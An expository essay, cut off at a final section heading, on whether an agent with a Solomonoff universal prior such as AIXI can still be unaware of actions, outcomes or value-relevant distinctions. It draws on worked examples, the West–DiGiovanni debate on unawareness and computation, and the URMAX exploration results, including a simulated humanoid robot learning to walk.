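# Unawareness of actions, outcomes and value-relevant distinctions under a complete predictive prior

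## What does a universal prior cover, and what is unawareness?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. On the standard account, the agent has a set of options, a probability for each way the world might be, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities, and a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. This account presupposes a complete list of the possibilities, which real agents rarely have. They overlook things they could do and things that could happen, and sometimes they realise only afterwards that two situations they had treated as the same differ in a way they care about. Economists, computer scientists and, more recently, philosophers study these gaps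 under the name of unawareness.

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a universal prior. A prior is a probability distribution that an agent holds before it has any evidence, and this one gives some weight to every pattern a computer program could generate. It is a distribution over observations and contains no options or utilities. An agent that starts from it seems to have every hypothesis in mind from the outset, with no new ones left to discover. Whether the agent could still discover a new action, a new kind of outcome or a new distinction worth caring about depends on what the prior covers and on what it means to be unaware of something.

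### A mixture of every predictor

Take a sequence of symbols that arrive one at a time from a finite alphabet, say 0 and 1. A predictor ν assigns to every finite string x a probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. Its forecast for the next symbol follows by division: the probability of a 1 after x is ν(x1)/ν(x). Someone who does not know which predictor to trust can average several of them. Give each predictor a positive weight w_ν, with weights that add up to at most one, and the mixture is

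ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(x).

Bayes' rule updates the weights as symbols arrive. After the string x, the weight of ν is w_ν ν(x)/ξ(x), so weight shifts toward the predictors that gave x a high probability. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) write the mixture's next forecast as the average of its members' forecasts under the current weights.

An example with three predictors illustrates this. The first treats each bit as a fair coin toss and has prior weight 1/2. The second predicts only ones and has prior weight 3/8. The third predicts strictly alternating bits, beginning with 1, and has prior weight 1/8. The observed bits are 1, 0, 1, 0.

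| String so far | Mixture's probability for the latest bit | Weight of fair coin | Weight of all ones | Weight of alternation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | – | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1010 | 5/6 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 |

The second bit eliminates the all-ones predictor, which gave a 0 no probability. Each later bit doubles the alternating predictor's weight relative to the coin's, because the alternating predictor gives that bit probability 1 and the coin gives it 1/2. The mixture assigns probability 9/10 to the fifth bit being a 1.

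The mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. That is, ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x) for every string x and every member ν. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance and derives its convergence results from it. In the example, ξ(1010) is 5/32, of which the alternating predictor contributes 4/32.

Dominance turns directly into a limit on prediction errors. Suppose that a predictor pays a penalty each time a symbol arrives, equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that symbol. A forecast of certainty that comes true costs nothing and a forecast of 1/2 costs one bit. Over a whole string the penalties add up to −log ν(x). Taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality gives

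−log ξ(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + log(1/w_ν).

So the mixture's total log loss never exceeds ν's by more than log(1/w_ν) bits, however long the string. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a two-line proof that makes no assumption about where the string came from. In the example, the alternating predictor has zero loss. The mixture's loss is about 2.7 bits after four symbols and will never exceed 3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 8) if the alternation continues forever.

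But the small mixture cannot learn the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. After three bits only the coin is left, and the mixture will forecast 1/2 forever because none of its members contains the pattern. Solomonoff's idea was to close such gaps by including everything a computer could do. The usual definition mixes all lower-semicomputable semimeasures, a slightly wider class than the computable probability distributions over sequences, because no program can list exactly those distributions. A semimeasure ν is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than that of x. This shortfall, called the semimeasure loss, arises because a program can stop producing output. "Lower-semicomputable" means that some program can produce ever higher estimates that converge on ν(x), although there may be no way to tell how close the latest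 estimate is. A program can list all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, and, as Sterkenburg explains, their mixture is also a member of the class.

The conventional weight is w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. A predictor that takes ten more bits to specify than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. With these weights, the mixture's surplus penalty relative to ν is at most K(ν) bits.

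If the sequence does come from some computable source μ, a stronger result holds. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states it as Solomonoff's theorem: for binary sequences, the expected sum over all time of the squared differences between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2. For a source with a 100-bit description, this bound is about 35. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts over an infinite sequence is below 3,500. That may be a lot of mistakes for a short-lived agent, but the same mixture has a finite bound for every computable source.

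No program can compute the forecasts of ξ exactly. Li and Teng proved, for a close relative of ξ, that a predictor can approximate the mixture well on average and still make extra errors in proportion to 1/w_μ when the true source has a small weight. The weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine (a machine that can run every program), because that choice sets the program lengths. For any given string, one can choose two machines whose priors for it differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

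### Moves, percepts and policies

So far, the predictor has had no effect on the sequence. An agent's choices affect what it sees next, so its prior has to allow for that. The best-known model of an agent with a universal prior is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is also running the player.

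At each step, AIXI outputs one symbol from a finite alphabet and receives one from a second finite alphabet. The symbol it receives is a percept, such as a camera image. Papers on AIXI call the output symbols actions, but they are closer to basic moves, such as single motor commands or keystrokes. An ordinary action like writing a letter takes thousands of them. The history is the alternating record a₁e₁a₂e₂… of moves and percepts. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allows any finite alphabets, but the designer must choose them before defining the agent, and they never change afterwards.

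A hypothesis about the environment now takes the form ν(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t): the probability that the environment returns the percepts on the left if the agent makes the moves on the right. The environment may react to moves the agent has already made and not to later ones. It assigns no probability to the moves themselves. The universal prior for this setting is again a weighted sum over all lower-semicomputable hypotheses of the right form,

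ξ(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t),

and dominance holds as before, separately for each sequence of moves.

What the agent chooses is a policy. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines this as a function from the history so far to the next move. Let u be a utility function on histories and m the number of steps in the agent's life. The agent follows the policy

π* = argmax_π Σ ξ(e₁…e_m || a₁…a_m) · u(a₁e₁…a_m e_m),

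where the sum runs over all percept sequences e₁…e_m, each a_t is the move that π prescribes after the history up to that point, and "argmax" picks out the policy for which the sum is largest. In Hutter's original version every percept includes a number, the reward, and u is simply the total reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put a much wider class of utility functions in its place.

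Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of two steps, and its utility is the number of times a lamp lights up. In one environment, with weight 3/4, the left button lights the lamp and the right one does nothing. In the other, with weight 1/4, the buttons are reversed. Pressing left twice has an expected utility of 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. Pressing left and then switching if the lamp stays dark has 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.75, and no policy does better. This policy already includes learning, because it specifies what to do if the first press fails. Hutter writes the same calculation as alternating maxima and sums, which can be worked out backwards. One finds the best last move for every possible history, averages over the percepts that might precede it, and then finds the best move before that.

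The options in this comparison are whole policies. With two moves and two percepts, there are 8 policies over two steps, 128 over three and 32,768 over four, each a string of instructions in the same two symbols.

The universal prior supplies only the factor ξ in the formula. The policies come from the alphabet of moves, and somebody has to provide u.

### Having no thought of a possibility

Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the difference in *Beyond Uncertainty*. A conservationist considers releasing a moth to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her credence (her degree of belief) that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.9, and her credence that it won't is 0.1. This is ordinary uncertainty, because she has considered both possibilities and evidence could change her credences.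 But it never occurs to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, so she has not assigned that possibility any credence, high or low.

An outcome she has thought of can change her decision even if she gives it a very small probability, whereas one she has not thought of cannot, however likely it is. Suppose that eradicating the cactus is worth 100 to her, a failed release −10, and carrying on as before 0. With a 90% chance of eradication, releasing the moth has an expected utility of 89. If she then considers that the moth might become a pest, and gives that outcome a probability of only 1% and a value of −10,000, the expected utility of a release falls to about −12, and she should not release the moth.

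Being unaware of a possibility differs from giving it probability zero, although in both cases the possibility has no effect on the choice. On the standard account, an agent who has credences about a proposition also has credences about its negation. If the conservationist gives probability zero to the moth's becoming a pest, she is certain that it will not, and would bet against it at any odds. An unaware conservationist has no opinion either way, and merely being asked the question may well make her start to worry. Similarly, in the small mixture of predictors, the all-ones predictor has weight zero after the second bit because the evidence ruled it out, whereas the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 has no weight because the mixture never included it.

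Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness in this broad sense includes both the Icelandic planners who chose hydropower over coal in 1904 with no thought of a warming climate and anyone who knows a fact but forgets it when deciding. Grouping these cases seems reasonable for people, since the effect on the decision is the same. But an ideal agent with unlimited memory and computing time does not forget things, so it could be unaware only in the first way, by being unable to represent the possibility at all.

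An agent, such as someone choosing between two job offers, may fail to consider an action, an outcome or a distinction.

- She compares accepting the first with accepting the second, and it does not occur to her to ask the first employer for a later starting date, which would have suited her better than either. This is an unconsidered action. She may have ranked the options she had without any mistake.
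- She does not think of the chance that one of the firms will be sold and her post abolished within the year. This is an unconsidered outcome, and until she thinks of it she has neither a probability nor a utility for it.
- She notes that both jobs take forty hours a week and treats them as equal on that score. One of them is night work. If she had separated forty hours by day from forty hours by night she would have cared a good deal, for the sake of her sleep and health. Day and night work differ here by a value-relevant distinction, and by failing to draw it she has let a single utility stand for two situations that deserve different ones.

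The last case is easy to miss because it can occur even when she has all the information. She may have read the shift times in the contract, but her utility function does not depend on them.

### Committing to a policy in advance

Most accounts of rational choice have the agent update on each observation and then choose the best option from there. An updateless agent instead chooses the policy that is best from one fixed earlier standpoint and follows it without re-evaluating it after each observation. This makes practically no difference for AIXI, since a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal as percepts come in. It matters when other agents can predict the policy itself. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with the game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The other driver moves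 first but perfectly predicts Alice's response. Alice gets −10 from a crash, −1 if only she swerves, and 0 if only the other driver swerves. If she updates, she swerves after seeing the other driver dare, because −1 is better than −10. The other driver foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. If she is updateless, she decides beforehand to dare whatever happens. The other driver foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0.

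Alice's policy may be a bad one if she overlooked a possibility when she chose it. Suppose there are also reckless drivers, who dare no matter what they predict. If p is the probability of meeting one, always daring has an expected utility of −10p, while swerving when the other driver dares has −1, so always daring is the wrong policy when p exceeds 1/10. If Alice had never thought of reckless drivers, she would still commit to it. An agent that reconsiders at every step could see the oncoming car and swerve. Updateless Alice has given up such reconsideration, and she judges her policy from a standpoint that doesn't include reckless drivers. The danger is greater the earlier she commits, since she has had less time to think, but games like this give an advantage to whoever commits first. Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness, in which Alice remains updateless but judges her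 policy by the prior she should have had at the outset, given what she is aware of now.

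## How does a complete prior seem to rule out unawareness?

Alice chose a bad policy because reckless drivers had no place in her prior. A universal prior would have included them. A driver who dares no matter what is a very simple environment, so a short program describes him, and the mixture gives that program a fair amount of weight before Alice has seen a single car. She would then have had no overlooked driver to discover and no prior to revise. The same seems to hold for every other computable way in which a road, an employer or a moth might behave. Stated generally, this is the completeness argument:

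1. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis about how an agent's percepts depend on its moves.
2. An agent's awareness grows only when it takes up a hypothesis that had no weight in its prior.
3. Every hypothesis that the agent could take up is computable.
4. Therefore, the awareness of an agent with a universal prior never grows.

The numbered version is a reconstruction. The closest published argument is a passage on the problem of old evidence in Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). Long before Einstein, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory does not explain, which Einstein's theory later explained. A Bayesian who adds Einstein's theory at that point has to choose its prior after seeing the data, and has to worry that someone built the theory to fit them. Under a universal prior, a theory H has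 had the weight 2^(−K(H)) all along, whether or not anyone had thought of it. A theory with the data written into it is at least as complex as the data, so if the data take 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is at most about 2^(−1000). Hutter concludes that the universal class contains all hypotheses from the start, "including yet unknown or unnamed ones", and that, at least in theory, nobody needs to enlarge it. The passage concerns prediction, and Hutter mentions decisions only at the end of the paper, as a possible extension.

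Premise 2 fits the usual account of why Bayesians can't learn a hypothesis they left out. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, point out that for a standard Bayesian, a hypothesis formulated late has probability zero forever, because Bayes' rule multiplies existing weights and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. They examine several ways to add new hypotheses. In one, the agent gives the new hypothesis a probability p and multiplies all the old probabilities by 1 − p. The small mixture of three predictors could have used such a rule once only the fair coin was left. Someone who then thought of the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 might have given it a probability of 1/2 and cut the coin's to 1/2. A universal mixture doesn't need this step because it contained the pattern from the beginning.

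But this may not be the only way for awareness to grow. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that awareness growth is an increase in the capacity to discern, and that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to describe it. If that is right, a job-seeker who comes to distinguish night work from day work has grown in awareness even if no hypothesis about the two firms has gone from zero to positive weight, so the "only" in premise 2 looks too strong.

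Premise 3 is usually unstated, and it is also contested. Hutter defends it by noting that a physical system no program could simulate would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a mechanical procedure can. Sterkenburg considers the computability of nature an inductive assumption like any other, and a hard one to evaluate. The dispute probably matters less than it seems, because the limit on the mixture's surplus log loss holds wherever the sequence comes from.

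Another of Sterkenburg's results, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is a bigger problem for real agents. For any predictor that a program can run, a program can also generate a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence, forever. So every agent that can calculate its own forecasts fails to learn some computable pattern. The universal mixture avoids this only because no program can calculate its forecasts. This is one reason Sterkenburg and de Heide hold that a Bayesian cannot include every possible truth in a prior, "not even in theory". The completeness argument therefore applies at best to an ideal agent.

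### The policies and the utility function

Even an ideal agent chooses a policy using a prior ξ, a set of policies to compare and a utility function u. All three premises are about ξ, so such an agent could satisfy them and still have a gap in its set of policies or its utility function.

Suppose Nora and Omar are at a door with two buttons, marked 0 and 1. The correct sequence of two presses opens it. The lock gives no sign after the first press, so a policy is a string of two presses. Nora and Omar have the same prior and have seen the same evidence, which points strongly to 01, the correct code. Both value an open door at 1 and a shut one at 0. Nora compares all four strings, but Omar compares only 00 and 11 because it has not occurred to him to press two different buttons.

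| Presses | Probability that the door opens (Nora and Omar) | Does Nora compare it? | Does Omar compare it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 01 | 0.97 | yes | no |
| 10 | 0.01 | yes | no |
| 11 | 0.01 | yes | yes |

Nora presses 01, with an expected utility of 0.97, while Omar can do no better than 0.01. They predict the lock equally well, since they give the same probability to every result of every string and so have the same log loss on any record of presses. More evidence doesn't help Omar. If he tries 00 and then 11 and the door stays shut, Bayes' rule raises his probability that the code is 01 from 97% to about 99%, but he still doesn't press it.

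The completeness argument is partly right about this case, because Omar needs no new hypothesis. The interactive prior has a value for every string of basic moves, whether or not the agent has considered that string as an option, so once Omar thinks of 01 he can look up its probability without a special rule for fitting a new option into his beliefs. A universal prior similarly covers any outcome that shows up as a pattern in the percepts. If the conservationist's moth starts eating native plants, she will see it, and the prior would have given some weight to percepts like that before she released any insects.

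AIXI could not make Omar's mistake, because it maximises over every policy that its alphabet allows. The prior is not what prevents the mistake, since a designer who combined the same prior with a shorter list of policies would get an agent like Omar.

The utility function can fall short in the same way even when the prior and the policies are complete. Suppose Ines and Paul can each take one of two trays of shiny yellow stones. The left tray holds ten stones, each with a 90% chance of being pyrite (fool's gold). The right tray holds four stones, all certain to be gold. Ines's utility is the number of gold stones she gets. Paul's is the number of shiny yellow stones he gets, because he has never distinguished gold from pyrite in what he values. For Ines, the left tray has an expected utility of 1 and the right tray 4, so she takes the right one. For Paul, the expected utilities are 10 and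 4, so he takes the left one.

Paul predicts as well as Ines does. Gold rubbed on unglazed porcelain leaves a yellow streak and pyrite a greenish-black one, and Paul and Ines both expect about nine dark streaks from the left tray. When Paul rubs his stones and gets nine dark streaks, he has no reason to revise his beliefs. His prior already distinguishes the two kinds of stone, in the sense that it contains hypotheses on which they behave differently, but his utility function gives both the same value. He may have thought about pyrite and decided that he likes it just as much as gold, in which case he isn't making a mistake. Or he may not have drawn the distinction, and would care a good deal if he did. His prior is the same in both cases.

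In Hutter's original version of AIXI, this problem seems to go away because the reward is part of the percept and the prior predicts it along with everything else. If a dealer paid Paul for each piece of gold and nothing for pyrite, and the payments were his rewards, Paul would soon learn to take the right tray, but the dealer would have distinguished gold from pyrite for him.

### Is computation all that is missing?

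A defender of the completeness argument can say that Omar hasn't finished thinking. Two buttons make only four strings, and a little more calculation would have turned up 01. On this view, a bounded agent lacks only computation, never a possibility. Hutter (2009) takes a similar view in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writing that the theory behind AIXI solves all the conceptual problems of artificial intelligence and that "only" computational ones remain. He also describes AIXItl, a scaled-down AIXI that outperforms any other agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per move. AIXItl needs on the order of t · 2^l steps. At 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30, so a shortage of computing time could explain many oversights, including most failures to find a useful sequence of moves.

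West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that human reasoners can be unaware of something because they haven't done the necessary computation. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie. She then realizes that a campaign against beef could increase the total number of days animals spend on factory farms. She has received no new evidence, and an ideal Bayesian would have drawn the conclusion at once. According to West, she had lacked the computation that combines the two facts.

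If so, one can try to estimate how much of it is still outstanding. Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better option A is than option B, and let V* be the estimate she would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that she cannot predict in which direction further thought will move her, because if she could foresee a lower estimate, she should lower it now. Her expected V* is then v. Let R be the total of the squared revisions she still expects to make. Since successive revisions are uncorrelated, R is also the variance of V*. A standard inequality due to Cantelli then limits the probability that reflection will reverse her ranking:

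P(reversal) ≤ R/(R + v²).

With v = 3, the probability is at most 1/10 when R = 1 and at most 1/2 when R = 9. In the second case, the agent should keep thinking.

The inequality is sound, so the argument depends on R. West proposes to estimate R by extrapolating from the sizes of past revisions, on the assumption that people tend to think first of the considerations they themselves would judge most important. West calls this the key controversial claim and admits that a persuasive set of examples is hard to put together. He supports it by analogy with the chess engine Stockfish, which searches for longer when its preferred move changes often. In West's example, the engine extends its search when its choice switches at the sixteenth round. The choice switches back at the eighteenth, and the engine stops at the twentieth, once the choice has been the same for three rounds. Pedro Afonso objected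 in a comment on the essay that such rules work in chess because engines have been trained on huge numbers of similar games, whereas the future may not resemble anything people have practised on. West replied that the inequality holds whatever the distribution, but agreed that some scepticism about the estimate of R is warranted.

Another difficulty with chess as a model of unawareness is that the rules give the engine a complete list of legal moves and define winning, so only the consequences are left to work out. West's formula also starts from two given options and a way of valuing them. A small probability that the ranking of A and B will reverse therefore doesn't rule out having overlooked a third option, C. For example, Omar could reflect on whether 00 is better than 11 until R is zero and never think of 01.

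West's essay replies to Anthony DiGiovanni, who treats unawareness as a separate problem from limited computation. DiGiovanni is concerned with people who want to improve the whole future, impartially considered. He thinks the outcomes they can conceive of are too coarse to have a well-defined expected value, and that other outcomes don't occur to them at all. He contrasts them with an imaginary agent who can picture a representative sample of possible futures in fairly precise detail. That agent may be very uncertain and have limited powers of thought, but she has at least weighed the most important consequences. DiGiovanni takes past discoveries that showed an apparently good intervention to be bad as evidence that more such discoveries will come, and he concludes that people should suspend judgement about which interventions are better overall. West uses the same discoveries as data for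 estimating R.

West's reading seems right for the beef example, where both facts were already known, and DiGiovanni's seems right for someone who has no hypothesis from which to start calculating. An agent with a universal prior always has such a hypothesis, at least about percepts, which makes it a much better case for the computational view than any human. West and DiGiovanni disagree about how well people can evaluate the consequences of their options, but both assume that there is a utility function to evaluate them with.

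"Only computation" also covers more here than a faster machine could supply. Sterkenburg shows that the universal forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but the estimates may move up or down along the way, and the program cannot compute how close they are. An agent that has to act must stop the program at some point. If it uses a computable rule for stopping, the resulting predictor is computable, and some simple sequence like the one described above will defeat it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge with one another, so two bounded agents who approximate the same prior could keep disagreeing no matter how long they observe. Macé and colleagues list "logical unawareness" among the problems their account of open-minded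 agents leaves unsolved.

Suppose, then, that the agent is given the exact values of ξ. For any oversight, we can ask whether unlimited computation on the prior alone would produce the missing item. It would for Omar, because the prior has an entry for every string of moves, and going through the entries turns up 01 along with its probability of 0.97. Paul's oversight is different. He and Ines have the same prior, so any computation that uses nothing else gives both of them the same result, but her utility function separates gold from pyrite and his does not. The computation could list every difference between the stones that will ever show up in Paul's percepts, but it could not determine which of those differences he should care about.

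## Can an agent with a fixed set of basic moves discover a new action?

Omar could press both buttons on the door but hadn't thought of pressing them in the order 01, so his new action is a sequence of basic moves he already has. Suppose a locksmith adds a third button, marked 2, and changes the code to 02. Nora compares every string of 0s and 1s, but none of them contains a 2, so she would need a basic move from outside her alphabet.

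A swimmer who learns the butterfly stroke is in Omar's position, because she uses muscles she already had. So is a robot that learns to walk by finding a good series of motor commands. A robot that gets an extra arm, with motors its software has never controlled, is in Nora's position.

### Searching for an unknown action

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, modelled an agent who suspects that she is missing some actions and can look for them. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of planning in robotics and economics. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each transition. Normally the agent knows every action. In this version she knows only some of the ordinary actions and can play only those she knows. She can also play an explore action, which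 leaves the state unchanged and may reveal an action she didn't know.

Exploring can mean trying keys in an unfamiliar video game, thinking about a chess position or looking for a proof technique. Halpern and colleagues imagine a huge space of potential actions, only a few of them useful, such as all combinations of key presses, mouse movements and eye movements in front of a webcam. They leave this space out of the formal model because a beginner may not think of it that way. The model includes only the discovery probability D(j,t), which is the probability that the t-th exploration reveals a new action, given that j actions are still missing and the previous t − 1 explorations revealed none.

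How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so D rises. If someone tests random items from a fixed space, D stays constant. Halpern and colleagues expect D to fall when someone looking for a proof gets discouraged by repeated failures.

An agent who doesn't suspect that anything is missing has no reason to explore, and the model doesn't cover her. It could apply to Omar only if he wondered whether there is another way to open the door.

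### When exploration is enough

Suppose that one action is missing. Add up the discovery probabilities for the first T explorations:

Ψ(T) = D(1,1) + D(1,2) + … + D(1,T).

The probability that all T explorations fail is the product of the terms 1 − D(1,t). Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−Ψ(T)). If Ψ grows without limit, an agent who keeps exploring will find the action with probability 1. If Ψ converges and no single exploration is certain to succeed, she has a positive probability of never finding it.

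Halpern and colleagues turned this into results about near-optimal play. Play is near-optimal if, after enough time, its average reward is within any chosen margin of the best policy's, with any chosen probability below 1. The best policy is the one that would be best for an agent who knows all the actions.

- If D(1,t) is below 1 for every t and Ψ converges, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play.
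- If Ψ diverges, the agent can learn to play near-optimally.
- She can do so in polynomial time exactly when there are constants m₁ > 0 and m₂ such that Ψ(T) ≥ m₁ ln T + m₂ for all T.

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the quantities that make the problem hard, such as the numbers of states and actions and the accuracy required. The conditions use D(1,t) because a state with only one missing action is the hardest case. These three examples show how much depends on the rate at which D falls:

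| D(1,t) | Ψ(T) | Probability that T explorations all fail | Explorations for a 99% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/(t+1)² | never exceeds 0.645 | (T+2)/(2(T+1)) | no number is enough |
| 1/(t+1) | about ln T − 0.42 | 1/(T+1) | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 T | 0.99^T | 459 |

In the top row, the chance of success is 1/4 on the first exploration, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The probability that every exploration so far has failed is 3/4 after one, about 0.545 after ten and about 0.5005 after a thousand. It approaches 1/2 but never drops below it, so the action stays undiscovered forever with probability 1/2. If the known action earns r₁ per step and the missing one r₂, the agent's expected average reward can't exceed the midpoint of r₁ and r₂. This holds even if she knows that exactly one action is missing and what it would earn. Halpern and colleagues compare her to someone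 looking for a proof that P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science. That person knows a proof would be very valuable but doesn't know what it is.

With D = 1/(t+1), the agent finds the action almost surely, but the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. A constant D of 0.01 takes longer to reach a 99% chance of success, but it reaches 99.99% after 917 explorations, compared with 9,999 when D = 1/(t+1).

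Ψ can also diverge too slowly to be of much use. If Ψ(T) is ln(ln T + 1), the probability of failure falls roughly as 1/(ln T + 1), and reaching a 99% chance of success takes about 10^43 explorations. Discovery is certain in the limit, but the time needed grows exponentially with the confidence required.

The algorithm behind the positive results, URMAX, adapts an earlier one called RMAX. RMAX assumes that any action it hasn't yet tested in a state will bring the highest possible reward, so it tests everything. It gradually replaces this assumption with observed frequencies. URMAX applies the same idea to the explore action. In each state it explores until Ψ reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With ten states and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 6.7. Reaching it takes 669 explorations if D is 0.01 and about 1,220 if D is 1/(t+1).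 If D is 1/(t+1)², Ψ never reaches the threshold. URMAX doesn't need the number of states or actions in advance, because it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them.

All this assumes that D does not fall when more actions are missing. The full version of the paper, *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), gives an example without this assumption, D(j,t) = 1/(t+j), where t explorations all fail with probability j/(t+j). An agent who knows that at most 100 actions are missing has at least a 99% chance of finding one in 9,900 explorations. Without such a bound she can never safely stop, because after t failures there might be 9t actions left, and the probability of failing that many times would then have been 90%.

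### A simulated robot learns to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), Rong, Halpern and Saxena applied URMAX to a simulated DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot 45 centimetres tall with 20 joint motors. The robot started in the middle of an arena with a 5-metre radius and earned reward for moving outwards. A basic move set a target position for every joint, and an action was a sequence of four such moves lasting about half a second. An action counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall over.

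Since joints can take any position within a range, Rong and colleagues had to decide how finely to divide these ranges. At level 2, six leg and ankle joints had two positions each and the other joints had one. That gives 2^6 = 64 basic moves and 64^4 sequences of four. At level 3, the six joints had three positions each, which gives 729 basic moves and 729^4 sequences. Rong and colleagues tested sequences at random at both levels. In another trial, they allowed ten positions for each ankle and used a human expert's hints about the directions in which the joints should move. They also gave the robot a ready-made action for standing up and had it assume that the mirror image of a useful action was probably useful too. Each trial lasted 24 hours.

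| Trial | Possible sequences | Useful actions found | Best average reward (metres per action) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search, level 2 | 16,777,216 | 131 | 0.043 |
| Random search, level 3 | 282,429,536,481 | 89 | 0.068 |
| Search with hints | 6,553,600,000,000 | 180 | 0.084 |

Trying every level-3 sequence once, at half a second each, would take about 4,500 years. A fourth position per joint would raise the number of sequences to about 280 trillion, and allowing three positions for all 20 joints would raise it to about 10^38. Exhaustive search is therefore infeasible, but an agent can evidently still find some useful actions.

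The robot found more than 15 gaits that took it to the edge of the arena without falling, some forwards and some, including the fastest, backwards. Rong and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. Playing random sequences never got the robot more than 0.34 metres before it fell. Repeating one useful action produced a single stable gait, with a speed of 0.0058 metres per second. They give URMAX's top speed as 0.084 metres per second, but their table has the same figure in metres per action, which would be about twice as fast. Either speed is well below the best known speed for this robot, 0.341 metres per second.

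With only one trial per setting, the differences could be due to luck. Rong and colleagues write that the finer division of the joints led to more useful actions, but the counts in their table fall from 131 to 89. The experiment does show that a short list of useful actions makes planning much easier. At the best level-3 rate, the robot needs about 74 actions, or 296 basic moves, to reach the edge. There are more than 10^800 possible sequences of 296 basic moves. In each state, URMAX only has to choose from the actions it has found so far, so it never searches those sequences.

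Rong and colleagues proved that random search leads to a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of possible sequences. If an expert's hints keep the discovery probability above some fixed constant, the time is instead polynomial in the number of useful actions, which is far smaller. But when the hints were bad, the robot did worse than with random search.

### An agent that can evaluate every sequence

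An ideal agent with a universal prior would not have to try the robot's sequences one at a time. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that with finite alphabets and a finite lifetime, there are finitely many possible behaviours, so an agent that knows its environment can analyse them all before acting. AIXI does the same using the universal mixture in place of a known environment, so its calculation includes all 282 billion level-3 sequences.

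The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply to such an agent. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot choose or evaluate an action before discovering it, and that every exploration might fail. With unlimited computation, the first exploration can list every sequence up to the agent's lifetime, so D(1,1) = 1. A slower agent that tries N sequences one by one, without repeats, has D(1,t) = 1/(N − t + 1), which reaches 1 on the last sequence. So an orderly search through sequences of limited length always succeeds eventually. Impossibility remains a risk for agents that search an unbounded space, or that search so badly that their chance of discovery keeps shrinking.

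For a real agent, "eventually" may be much too late. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses RSA encryption to illustrate the difference between needing data and needing computation. AIXI receives an encrypted message and the public key. The function that recovers the original message has a short description, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn it. But calculating that function means factoring a very large number, and the theory doesn't count the time this takes. Similarly, a good gait may follow from a few facts about the robot's joints and weight and still take billions of calculations to find. For a bounded agent, D measures how productive those calculations are, and the theorems about Ψ become relevant again.

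The ideal agent's evaluations also depend on its prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, but this doesn't guarantee that AIXI does best in every environment. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. It may never try an action that it evaluates as bad.

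### A known move that the agent never makes

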